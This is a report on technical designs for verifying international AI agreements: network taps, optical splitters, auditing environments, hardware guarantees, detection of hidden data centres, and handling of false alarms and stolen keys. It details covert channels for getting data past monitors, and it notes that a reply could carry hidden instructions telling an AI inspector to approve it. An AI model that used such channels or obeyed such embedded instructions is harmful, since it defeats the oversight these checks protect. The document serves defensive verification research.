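Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. For three decades, researchers tried to build electronics that two rivals could both trust to inspect warheads, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One system, CIVET, analysed radiation readings with jointly written software on simple hardware and showed inspectors only a "go" or "no go". Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Rerunning a large AI model is far more complicated than what either system did.

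In his design, each state therefore relies only on processors it made itself. The parts that both must inspect contain no digital logic and are mainly glass splitters, one-way links and equipment enclosures.

### From a customer's question to a hash

Suppose a customer sends a question to a data centre in the Prover's country. The question goes to a group of a few hundred AI chips whose only permitted connection to the outside is an optical cable. The model's reply leaves through the same cable in small packets. A network tap supplied by the Verifier receives a copy of the traffic and hashes it, as machine A did in the earlier example.

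The tap should be as simple as possible, with no software that anyone could reprogram, so it hashes groups of packets without detecting where each reply ends. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets in a group and one token in each packet. If two replies have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The Prover keeps a manifest listing which replies went into which hash. The Verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because a later audit will check it.

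If each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could guess the reply, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. A group of 100 packets has far too many possible combinations to guess. But very large groups take a lot of computation to audit. If one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean rerunning all of it.

In the first handoff, the tap sends the hash to the Verifier. The Prover has good reason to worry, because the tap is a rival's device that receives the Prover's customer data and could send out more than hashes. A **passive optical splitter** on the outgoing cable lets the Prover check. The simplest type is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one into the other. It has no transistors or software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The splitter gives the Prover an exact copy of whatever the tap sends,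 which the Prover compares with hashes calculated from its own record of the traffic.

This comparison checks only the bits, so the tap could still hide a message in the light that carries them, using tiny delays or changes of wavelength. The Prover therefore installs a relay that converts the tap's signal into electrical bits and sends them on with the Prover's own laser, at times the Prover chooses. This removes any message hidden in the original light or its timing. The tap also leaves timestamps out of its records, because their last digits could contain a message. Both parties instead note when each hash arrives.

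The Prover could use the relay to change or drop hashes. A second splitter after the relay therefore returns a copy of the relayed hashes to the tap, which compares them with the ones it sent. The tap also signs the hashes, so the Verifier would notice a changed one. Cankaya suggests that the tap could reveal missing hashes by regularly signing the root of a growing Merkle tree of all its hashes. He has not settled how the tap should raise an alarm. The Prover controls the relay on the tap's only cable and could block the alarm too, so the Verifier might have to treat silence as a warning.

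### Inside the auditing environment

The Verifier now has a hash but not the customer's question or the reply. Some months later, it picks this hash for an audit in the **auditing environment**, a sealed facility on the Prover's site that might need only three server racks. Confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

The Verifier's challenge enters through a **one-way link**. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The Prover can check this by attaching splitters and looking for light travelling the wrong way.

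In the next handoff, the Prover brings the original packets, the manifest entries, the model and the settings for the rerun. The Prover fails the challenge if it cannot produce the packets or if they do not match the hash, so it cannot substitute a more innocent conversation.

At least three small computer clusters examine the evidence. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They have different hardware, software and suppliers, and splitters give them all the same input. Each cluster reassembles the packets, checks the manifest and reruns the model. The owner of a cluster does not have to build AI chips to rerun the model, because it can use a fast commercial machine that never sees the claimed answer. Each cluster then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the reply served a forbidden purpose.

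In the last handoff, which releases the verdict, the clusters compare their results and send nothing out unless they match. The verdict then passes through a relay and splitters like those on the tap's cable. If everything is in order, the verdict may contain only the challenged hashes. If not, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The Verifier's cluster has had access to the Prover's weights, but it cannot include them in the verdict, because its output would no longer match the other clusters' outputs. If the Prover's cluster reported "compliant" every time, it could block an unfavourable verdict but not reverse it, and the disagreement would trigger an investigation.

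A small leak remains because the Verifier's cluster can deliberately give a wrong result, and the Verifier can learn something from the missing verdict. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and wants the parties to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The choice of which audit to spoil can carry more information. With 3,200 audits a day, a single deliberate fault could convey almost 12 bits. The leak is far too small to steal a model, but a few bits are enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a secret project.

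The comparison works best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a model is on a list. Whether a reply helped with a forbidden purpose is a matter of judgement, and Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors for this. If the three clusters use different inspectors, their results will sometimes differ even when no one is cheating, and if they use the same one, a single weakness can make all three wrong. A reply could also contain hidden instructions telling the inspector to approve it, a problem he lists as unsolved. But the Verifier can challenge old records again when better inspectors become available, so a cheat has to get past those as well.

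### The Secure Gateway Device

The most detailed design for the tap is the Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues described in June 2026. It sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world, for example just after the point where the encryption of internet traffic ends. A large site would probably need many, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

The device is meant only to make it infeasible to send the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables. It does not stop the work itself, or instructions hidden in customers' prompts.

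Besides hashing the contents of packets, the device overwrites some fields in their headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information. These are fields that the sender can set freely and could use to hide data. For example, a customer's computer picks a port number for each connection. By choosing between 5000 and 5001, it can send one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device can fill some of these fields with zeros, but others must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection.

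Whoever chose these unpredictable numbers could hide messages in them, so the Prover and the Verifier generate them together in a **coin-flip protocol**. Each party picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the Prover chose 1011 and the Verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as one party chose at random, and the commitments prevent either party from adjusting its number to the other's. A party that reveals last could refuse when it dislikes the result, so a refusal has to count as a fault. The parties prepare the numbers in advance and the device uses them in order, which avoids delays. Both parties can watch the outgoing traffic through splitters and check that each number is correct.

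Timing needs similar treatment. The device collects packets for a short time, such as 10 milliseconds, and sends them on at a fixed rate. A cheater could still vary how many packets it sends in each interval, or the order in which packets from different connections leave. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a fixed number of packets per connection and a fixed order.

They estimate how much data a Prover could still smuggle out. The first and last figures in the table are for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and the second is for one 100-gigabit link. In each case, they assume that the Prover uses the channel as fully as possible.

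| Hidden channel | Capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in the model's answers | 40 million bits a second | Exact re-execution |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond interval | About 1,900 bits a second | Fixed number of packets per connection |
| Replies broken off by fake hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Checks for suspicious failure rates |

The first channel is by far the largest. At 40 million bits a second, a Prover that had secretly trained a one-terabyte model could send it out in less than three days. The gateway cannot close this channel by itself, because the variations are in the contents of the replies. Closing it requires reruns that reproduce the Prover's output exactly, which depend on progress with the rounding problem.

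### What the gateway would cost

Both parties have to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit for 100,000 GPUs that produce 200 million tokens a second. Each token leaves in its own message of about 200 bytes, because chat services send replies to the customer word by word. In a year, this comes to

- 1,260 petabytes of messages for the Prover to keep, or 1.26 billion gigabytes;
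- 200 petabytes of hashes for the Verifier, if every message has its own hash.

The Prover would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, they would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Compression, larger messages and fewer hashes could reduce the volume of data by several orders of magnitude, but the estimate excludes servers, electricity and spare copies.

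They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. These estimates exclude guards, shielding and auditing environments, which may cost much more. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system would meet that target.

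The gateway exists only as a specification and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000 GPUs would send about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other researchers have built devices that clean headers at 100 gigabits a second, and hashing 410 gigabits a second would take up about 13 per cent of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. The German stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, though those devices do not have to withstand a hostile state. But nobody has combined all the parts of the gateway in hardware or had experts try to break it.

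The splitters remove the need for a shared processor, but both sides still have to trust the building and the people who guard it. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls the approach "watching the watchers" and says that it requires trust only in physics and basic cryptography, which is too strong for the system as a whole.

### The case for hardware that both sides trust

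Other researchers think that rivals could trust the same hardware. In *Part II* of a three-part series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip has a guarantee processor that monitors its work and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The design would be open source so that anyone could look for backdoors, and the processor would accept new rules only with the approval of agreed parties.

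The type of enclosure needed depends on the promise. Tamper-evident enclosures are enough to verify past work, because anyone who opened many of them would get caught. But a state that promises not to do something in future could later break the enclosures openly and do it anyway, so these promises need enclosures that permanently disable the chip before an attacker can get in.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred design puts the guarantee processor in the path of the data, for instance by replacing the part that connects the chip to the network. The AI chip would then not need to be trusted at all, because its data would have to pass through the processor. Unlike the gateway, FlexHEG could also examine work while it is running and stop it if it broke the rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the authorities would not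 need to know where such chips are, provided that nobody can tamper with them.

One drawback is that deployment could take years. If manufacturers built the guarantee processor into new AI chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that these chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster. Their target of having the system ready for large-scale use by 2027 is optimistic, since Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that FlexHEG would take two to five years to develop.

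The two camps disagree mainly about whether rivals can verify a small chip. Scher and Thiergart think it would be much easier to make one secure processor that everyone trusts than to redesign all AI chips to the same standard. Cankaya would reply that attackers can change the dopants in a small chip too. The nuclear record is not conclusive, because researchers did build very simple chips that both sides could accept. But a guarantee processor is far more complex, since it has to run general-purpose programs and keep up with an AI chip's data. Cankaya therefore has the stronger case for now between hostile states. FlexHEG looks more promising for a government and its own companies, because they may be willing to trust the same manufacturer. The approaches can also be combined, and Cankaya and colleagues would welcome transparent chips as extra protection.

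A second option is a data centre that both sides trust, where the Verifier could rerun part of the Prover's work. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order" and estimate that these partial reruns would take one to five years to develop. The rivals might need new AI hardware or very strict security, and the code and weights may be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

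Cankaya's auditing environment does the same job without a computer that everyone trusts, but it still needs a trusted facility. Both sides have to believe that nothing leaves the room except through the monitored cables, which is simpler to check than whether every chip inside can be trusted.

### Radio waves, power cables and guards

The gateway is useful only if data cannot leave except through the monitored cables. A Prover that controls the building could hide a radio transmitter in a server, or send signals through the power supply, sound or heat. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious of these channels. He proposes enclosures and filters to weaken the signals, and jammers to mask them with noise.

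He does not expect to block every hidden signal, and thinks that limiting them to less than a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry more than 10 megabytes of text a day. The limit would therefore protect against someone smuggling out a secretly trained model, but not against a hidden AI system sending short reports, such as the results of weapons research.

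The auditing environment needs stricter protection because the Verifier's own machines work with the Prover's weights there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. It is also much smaller, so intensive guarding is more practical. Shielded rooms for secret government work already exist, but their best power filters are made in small batches with a lot of manual assembly. Someone would have to design simpler filters that can be mass-produced.

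The dependence on guards and inspectors is perhaps the most obvious objection. Under Cankaya's assumptions, the parties would have to watch continuously

- who enters the data centre and which devices they touch;
- whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds;
- the cables of the taps and sensors;
- the outside of the site.

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. If a microscope is not enough, they could remove a splitter without notice and take it apart in a laboratory.

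An attacker might bribe an inspector or replace a device during installation. To counter bribery, Cankaya proposes teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. He also points out that a Prover gains little by switching off a tap, because the Verifier would notice the missing hashes. To cheat, the Prover would have to make the tap produce plausible hashes that hold up in a later audit. His draft does not yet settle how to install the devices securely, how to power them, or where the Verifier's end of the cable should be.

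Scher and Thiergart see this reliance on people partly as an advantage, because giving inspectors access can make up for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors who may read the code can recognise a forbidden training run without special hardware, but the Prover then has to reveal more of its secrets. Cankaya's design falls between the two extremes. Its inspectors examine cables and rooms but do not see the code or the weights.

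### Training and hidden work on monitored chips

The design suits a model that is answering questions better than one in training. Answers are small, so a few hundred chips can work inside one monitored perimeter and exchange large amounts of data only with one another. A large training run may use a whole data centre, so either the perimeter would have to surround all of it or the taps would have to read the much faster internal links. Copying random samples of the light on those links might be possible, but researchers are still studying whether splitters work well enough at such speeds.

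A Prover could also split a forbidden training run among many sites that each look harmless. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips might complete a large run together, so even small data centres may need monitoring. Their most practical remedy is to limit communication. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers but would be too slow for gradients, the large sets of corrections that chips exchange during training.

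Inspectors could enforce this limit with existing network equipment and cameras, without access to the code. However, a connection too slow for gradients may also be too slow for images and video. The limit would also become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication. Taps would help in that case, because a group of chips sending out gradients would have to disguise them as ordinary answers, and a rerun would not reproduce those answers.

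Undeclared work might also run on monitored chips and send out very little data. Cankaya's optional remedy is a **memory challenge**. The Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces under a time limit. If the machine had kept some memory free for other work, it would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while a request to another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. As far as he knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can measure this difference. The test would also interrupt normal work for tens of minutes if it covered the fast memory of a whole group of chips, and for hours if it included the disks.

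### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these devices can monitor a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before the Verifier is likely to miss it, measuring size in chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100.

| Chips | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
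|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | A building with coolers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Sites with 10,000 chips are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, mainly from satellite images. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. If a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

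How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's compute limit. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same site would need more than three years to reach. With 100,000 chips, it would take less than four months. Real training runs would take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. A strict limit is much easier to break in secret, but a loose one permits more of the work that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

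Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, their memory or the machines used to make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research institute Epoch AI linking 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Even if investigators found 99 per cent of all chips, some 200,000 would be missing, enough for twenty hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

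## What happens when a check fails or a machine is found compromised

When the Verifier challenges a record and the rerun gives a different answer, the developer may have cheated, but the cause could also be a hardware fault that changed a number, wrongly logged settings, or a faulty checking machine. The mismatch looks the same in each case, so the parties have to agree beforehand how to look for the cause. They also have to agree what happens to earlier verdicts if a machine turns out to be compromised.

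### Ten false alarms a day

If the Verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and 0.1 per cent of them fail for innocent reasons, an honest developer faces about ten false alarms a day. That is enough to discredit the scheme if the Verifier treats each one as a violation.

A developer can hide cheating among these alarms. If it falsifies 0.01 per cent of its records, the average rises from ten failures a day to eleven. The daily count normally varies by about three either way, so the Verifier couldn't detect the change from one day's count. Over 40 days, the Verifier would expect 400 failures from honest errors, give or take 20, and find about 440. That is suspicious but not conclusive. By then, a developer producing a billion records a day would have falsified four million. The Verifier also has to know the honest error rate, which a developer could inflate by using faulty equipment while the parties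 measure it.

Cankaya warns that such plausible deniability weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, where the loss was nine times the gain, deterrence required more than a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Even if a sample has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record, the combined chance is only 9.6 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance that the parties then blame the developer, which is too low to deter cheating. He also warns against the opposite mistake of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example.

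### What a repeat can clear up

Repeating a failed check removes most false alarms caused by random errors in the checking machine. If the repeat has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error, the ten daily false alarms fall to one every 100 days, with ten extra checks a day. But if each run detects a false record only half the time, and the Verifier dismisses every alarm that the repeat does not confirm, the Verifier will catch only a quarter of false records.

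Repeating a check does not help with systematic errors. If the developer logs a batch size of 32 by mistake when the server used 31, every rerun may round differently from the original. A bug in the checking software or a tolerance that is too strict will also cause the same false alarm each time. The parties can find many such errors in trials before the agreement takes effect, and Cankaya considers this testing essential. Cankaya has also demonstrated software that reproduces a chip's rounding exactly, which would remove one common cause of false alarms.

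A random fault in the developer's own cluster also causes a mismatch every time the check is repeated, because the wrong answer is already in the record. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found roughly one error per billion device-hours and another that found roughly thirty. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have one error about every two weeks. Such errors can explain an occasional mismatch, but not ten a day in a sample of 10,000.

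A single flipped bit can do lasting damage. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2021, one bit changed in the stored hash of an entry in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. A repair would have required finding data that matched the altered hash, which is infeasible, so Google Chrome retired the log (O'Brien, 2021, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*). Andrew, a contributor to the mailing list discussion of the failure, noted that the operator of an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, could repair it by correcting the entries it sent out. There was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, but the hashes alone could not have ruled out tampering. The failure did not affect web users (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021).

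### From a question to a decision

Cankaya wants an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves its details open because they are partly political. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. These responses, combined with a check on a third machine, could form a five-step procedure.

1. Both parties preserve the commitment, the data behind it and a copy of the checking machine's memory. They do this before anyone restarts the machine, since a restart could erase traces of an intruder.
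2. They repeat the check on a third machine with different hardware and software.
3. The Verifier asks for an explanation and, if necessary, for more information.
4. Inspectors examine the machines, cables and seals.
5. A body that both parties have appointed decides whether the cause was an error or a violation.

If the third machine's answer matches the log, the original checker was probably wrong. If it matches the checker's answer, the problem is probably in the log or the declared settings. Three different answers suggest that an important setting is missing. If the developer kept hashes of intermediate results, these can help narrow down the cause. One changed number in the middle of the computation looks like a hardware fault, while a different model would usually change the results from the first layer onwards.

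The explanation may resolve many cases. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. If doubts remain, the Verifier can concentrate its checks on the suspicious facility. Suppose ten of the 10,000 daily checks normally fall on one group of chips, and the developer falsifies 0.1 per cent of that group's records. Increasing the number of checks on the group from ten to 3,000 raises the chance of finding a false record from 1 per cent to 95 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency responds to some ambiguous findings by repeating a nuclear facility's inventory, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such a burden encourages the developer to keep good records.

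Further disclosure reduces the developer's secrecy. A test that normally returns only "pass" or "fail" could return more detail, though even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some training data. More people could also read the developer's declarations, starting with its own staff, who may notice a false one. As a last resort, the Verifier could read the code.

In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop a violation in those clusters but not one in a hidden data centre, and the economic cost would be high. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a developer cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. However, with ten false alarms a day, penalising each one would soon ruin an honest developer. Penalising only failures above an agreed rate would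 be fairer.

### Faults that carry a message

The Verifier may also cause a fault on purpose. In the auditing environment that Cankaya proposes, the Verifier's cluster works with the developer's secrets, and the environment releases a verdict only if all the clusters agree. The Verifier could program its cluster to return a wrong result if, for example, the model has more than a trillion parameters. The presence or absence of a verdict would then reveal whether the model is that large, which is one bit of information. The timing of a verdict can also carry a message.

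The limit has to allow for honest errors, and a generous limit leaks more than one might expect because the cluster can choose which checks to spoil. With 10,000 checks a day and at most ten faults, the capacity is about 111 bits a day:

log₂ [C(10,000, 0) + C(10,000, 1) + … + C(10,000, 10)] ≈ 111.

This is enough to leak a 256-bit decryption key in three days, which is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the site even when encrypted.

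The parties could reduce the leak by releasing only the number of failed checks, once a day at a fixed time. A count from zero to ten has eleven possible values, so it reveals at most 3.5 bits. Investigators would then have to work inside the facility to identify which checks failed. The parties could also count faults separately for each cluster and replace any cluster that often disagrees with the other two.

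### When the evidence is missing

An investigation needs the original data, so the agreement must say how long the developer has to keep it. In Alimoğlu's scheme, each commitment sets a retention period that begins when the commitment reaches the blockchain. If the period began when the recorder signed, a commitment made during a long network failure could expire before anyone saw it. But if the recorder never submits an unfavourable commitment, the retention period never begins. The recorder has to keep the input, the output, the context and the rules for comparing a rerun, because the check can't be done without all four.

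Customers' prompts may contain medical records or state secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that keeping the data for a few days might be enough when no discrepancy has appeared. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model, so cost is not the main obstacle to keeping it longer. But deleting data early prevents the later checks with better software that Cankaya wants, and it can be a serious problem if somebody discovers a key theft months later. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could choose a random sample of hashes without seeing the data, and the developer would keep only the data behind those hashes. They warn that a developer that learns the selection while it is still working could change its later work in response.

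If the data do not arrive, Alimoğlu's scheme returns "unavailable" whether the recorder refused, the network failed or the challenger's own equipment was faulty. The scheme has no proof of when the challenger asked for the data or whether the recorder delivered them. The parties could create this proof by registering each request in a transparency log and having machines in the auditing environment sign a receipt for each delivery. The recorder would then be responsible only for registered requests, and a receipt would show that it had met its obligation. A registered request without a receipt could still mean either refusal or a network failure, but network failure is a weaker excuse if the developer is also allowed to deliver the data on a disk by hand.

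Honest operators lose evidence too. In 2022, Chrome retired several more of DigiCert's logs after unrecoverable database failures (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). A developer should therefore keep copies of the evidence on separate systems.

### If somebody steals machine B's key

A stolen key can cast doubt on records that have already passed every check. Suppose a separate device has signed B's records with the same key since 1 January, and on 1 July investigators discover that somebody copied the key. The thief could have signed invented answers in B's name. Any grades from C and verdicts from D that depend on those answers would also be unreliable, even though C's and D's keys are safe.

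| What the parties know | Verdicts in doubt |
|---|---|
| The theft happened on 1 June, and they have independent evidence of when each record arrived | 30 |
| The theft happened on or after 1 April, and they have the same evidence | 91 |
| The theft happened on 1 June, but they have only the dates that B's device signed | 181 |

Independent timestamps matter because someone who steals a key can put any date on a forged record. If the Verifier received a record in May, somebody who stole the key in June cannot have forged it. In Cankaya's design, both parties note when each hash arrives, so a stolen key alone is not enough to backdate a record. The parties should still compare several clocks, because a clock can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, reports that after a database migration, a transparency log gave some entries timestamps that were days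 or weeks too late. An error that large could make a genuine record from May appear to date from the suspect period after the theft.

The parties can often repeat the work behind a doubtful verdict, depending on which machine was compromised.

| Compromised machine | Can the parties repeat its work? |
|---|---|
| A, which logs the questions and answers | No, because the original traffic is gone. Hashes that both parties received at the time may still confirm the log |
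| B, which reruns M | Yes, if A's log is sound and the developer kept the weights, questions and settings |
| C, which grades the answers | Yes, from the answers and the grading program |
| D, which releases the verdict | Yes, from the grades |

In the example, a replacement for B would have to rerun 30 tests of 10,000 questions each, and C and D would then process the new results. If the developer deleted its data after a week, most of those tests could no longer be checked. Reruns also cannot restore secrecy if the thief used the stolen key to obtain M's weights.

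### Chrome's response to a stolen key

*CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reported on 3 May 2020 that an attacker had compromised the signing key of CT2, another DigiCert log, at 7 p.m. the day before. The attacker had used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, and did not seem to have noticed the key. Rowley considered every receipt the log issued after that time suspect. The next day, DigiCert (2020) moved the start of the suspect period to 5 p.m., which shows how uncertain the time of a compromise can be.

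Chrome nevertheless accepted receipts in existing certificates if they dated from before the log stopped taking entries, about 24 hours after the break-in. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that an earlier cut-off would not have protected users any better, because every affected certificate also had a receipt from another log in good standing. Rejecting the log completely would have invalidated millions of certificates. He added that Chrome responds to accidents and deliberate misconduct in nearly the same way because it cannot tell them apart.

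A similar rule could work for B if a second B machine had signed the same results with its own key. The old verdicts could then stand for now, but at that stage they would depend on one machine instead of two. Using the earlier figure of 5 per cent per machine, the risk of a false result there rises from 0.25 to 5 per cent, so the Verifier should still rerun the most important tests.

### Renewing trust in a chip

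If the stolen key belongs to the chip that signs B's attestation reports, changing the key on the separate signing device is not enough. *Intel's Platform Security Guidance* describes TCB Recovery, Intel's procedure for restoring trust after it finds a weakness in the hardware or software that attestation depends on. Intel releases signed updates, which the machines' owners have to install. An updated machine can then prove that it is running the new version.

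Appraisers do not have to reject older machines at once. Intel recommends a grace period because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of users. Intel's service supplies the previous requirements by default for 12 months after a recovery begins, so an appraiser must request the "early" data to apply the new ones. An appraiser that overlooks this setting could accept an unpatched B for a year. The appraiser should also check the machine's status, the date of its last update and any security warnings, which Intel provides.

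Commercial users have struggled with these updates. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined Secret Network, a blockchain, and PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player, and found problems with both vendors' use of the update system. PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date, because its vendor could not expect ordinary users to update their firmware. A verification scheme has trained staff and fewer machines, so it can set a much shorter grace period.

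An update is less useful against the TEE.fail attack, which reads a key through the memory connection. On Intel's support forum, Elod asked in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* how an owner can restore a machine after such a theft, whether this requires a full TCB Recovery, and how long it takes. The parties would need those answers before relying on the chip again. Even then, a new key would be no safer if the thief still had access to the machine.

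### Who may declare a machine compromised

A developer that has failed a test has a reason to report that somebody stole its key. Nobody can prove that a key was never copied, and the developer could even publish its own key. The Verifier could make the same claim about its own machine to cancel a "pass" it dislikes.

Manufacturers also have this power. After a processor's servicing lifetime ends, Intel stops assessing it for weaknesses, and from the next TCB Recovery the chip no longer gets a positive attestation result. Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. A company's product schedule could therefore put a treaty's machines out of use, and a government might press the company to retire them sooner.

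The parties could make it easier to suspend a machine than to cancel its past verdicts. Either party could suspend a machine immediately, as long as a replacement takes over within a few days. Otherwise, repeated suspensions could block verification. Cancelling past verdicts would require evidence and the consent of two out of three bodies: the developer, the Verifier and a third party. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. The cut-off date for cancelling verdicts should follow a rule that the parties set before they knew which verdicts it would affect, much as Chrome followed its existing policy.

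A cancelled "fail" should lead to a rerun from the stored evidence, not become a "pass", so that a developer gains little by cancelling a correct result. The developer could still gain time to release a dangerous model, so the "fail" should remain in force until the rerun is complete. A cancelled "pass" should be suspended for the same period, which would delay an honest developer and give a hostile Verifier a reason to seek the third party's support.
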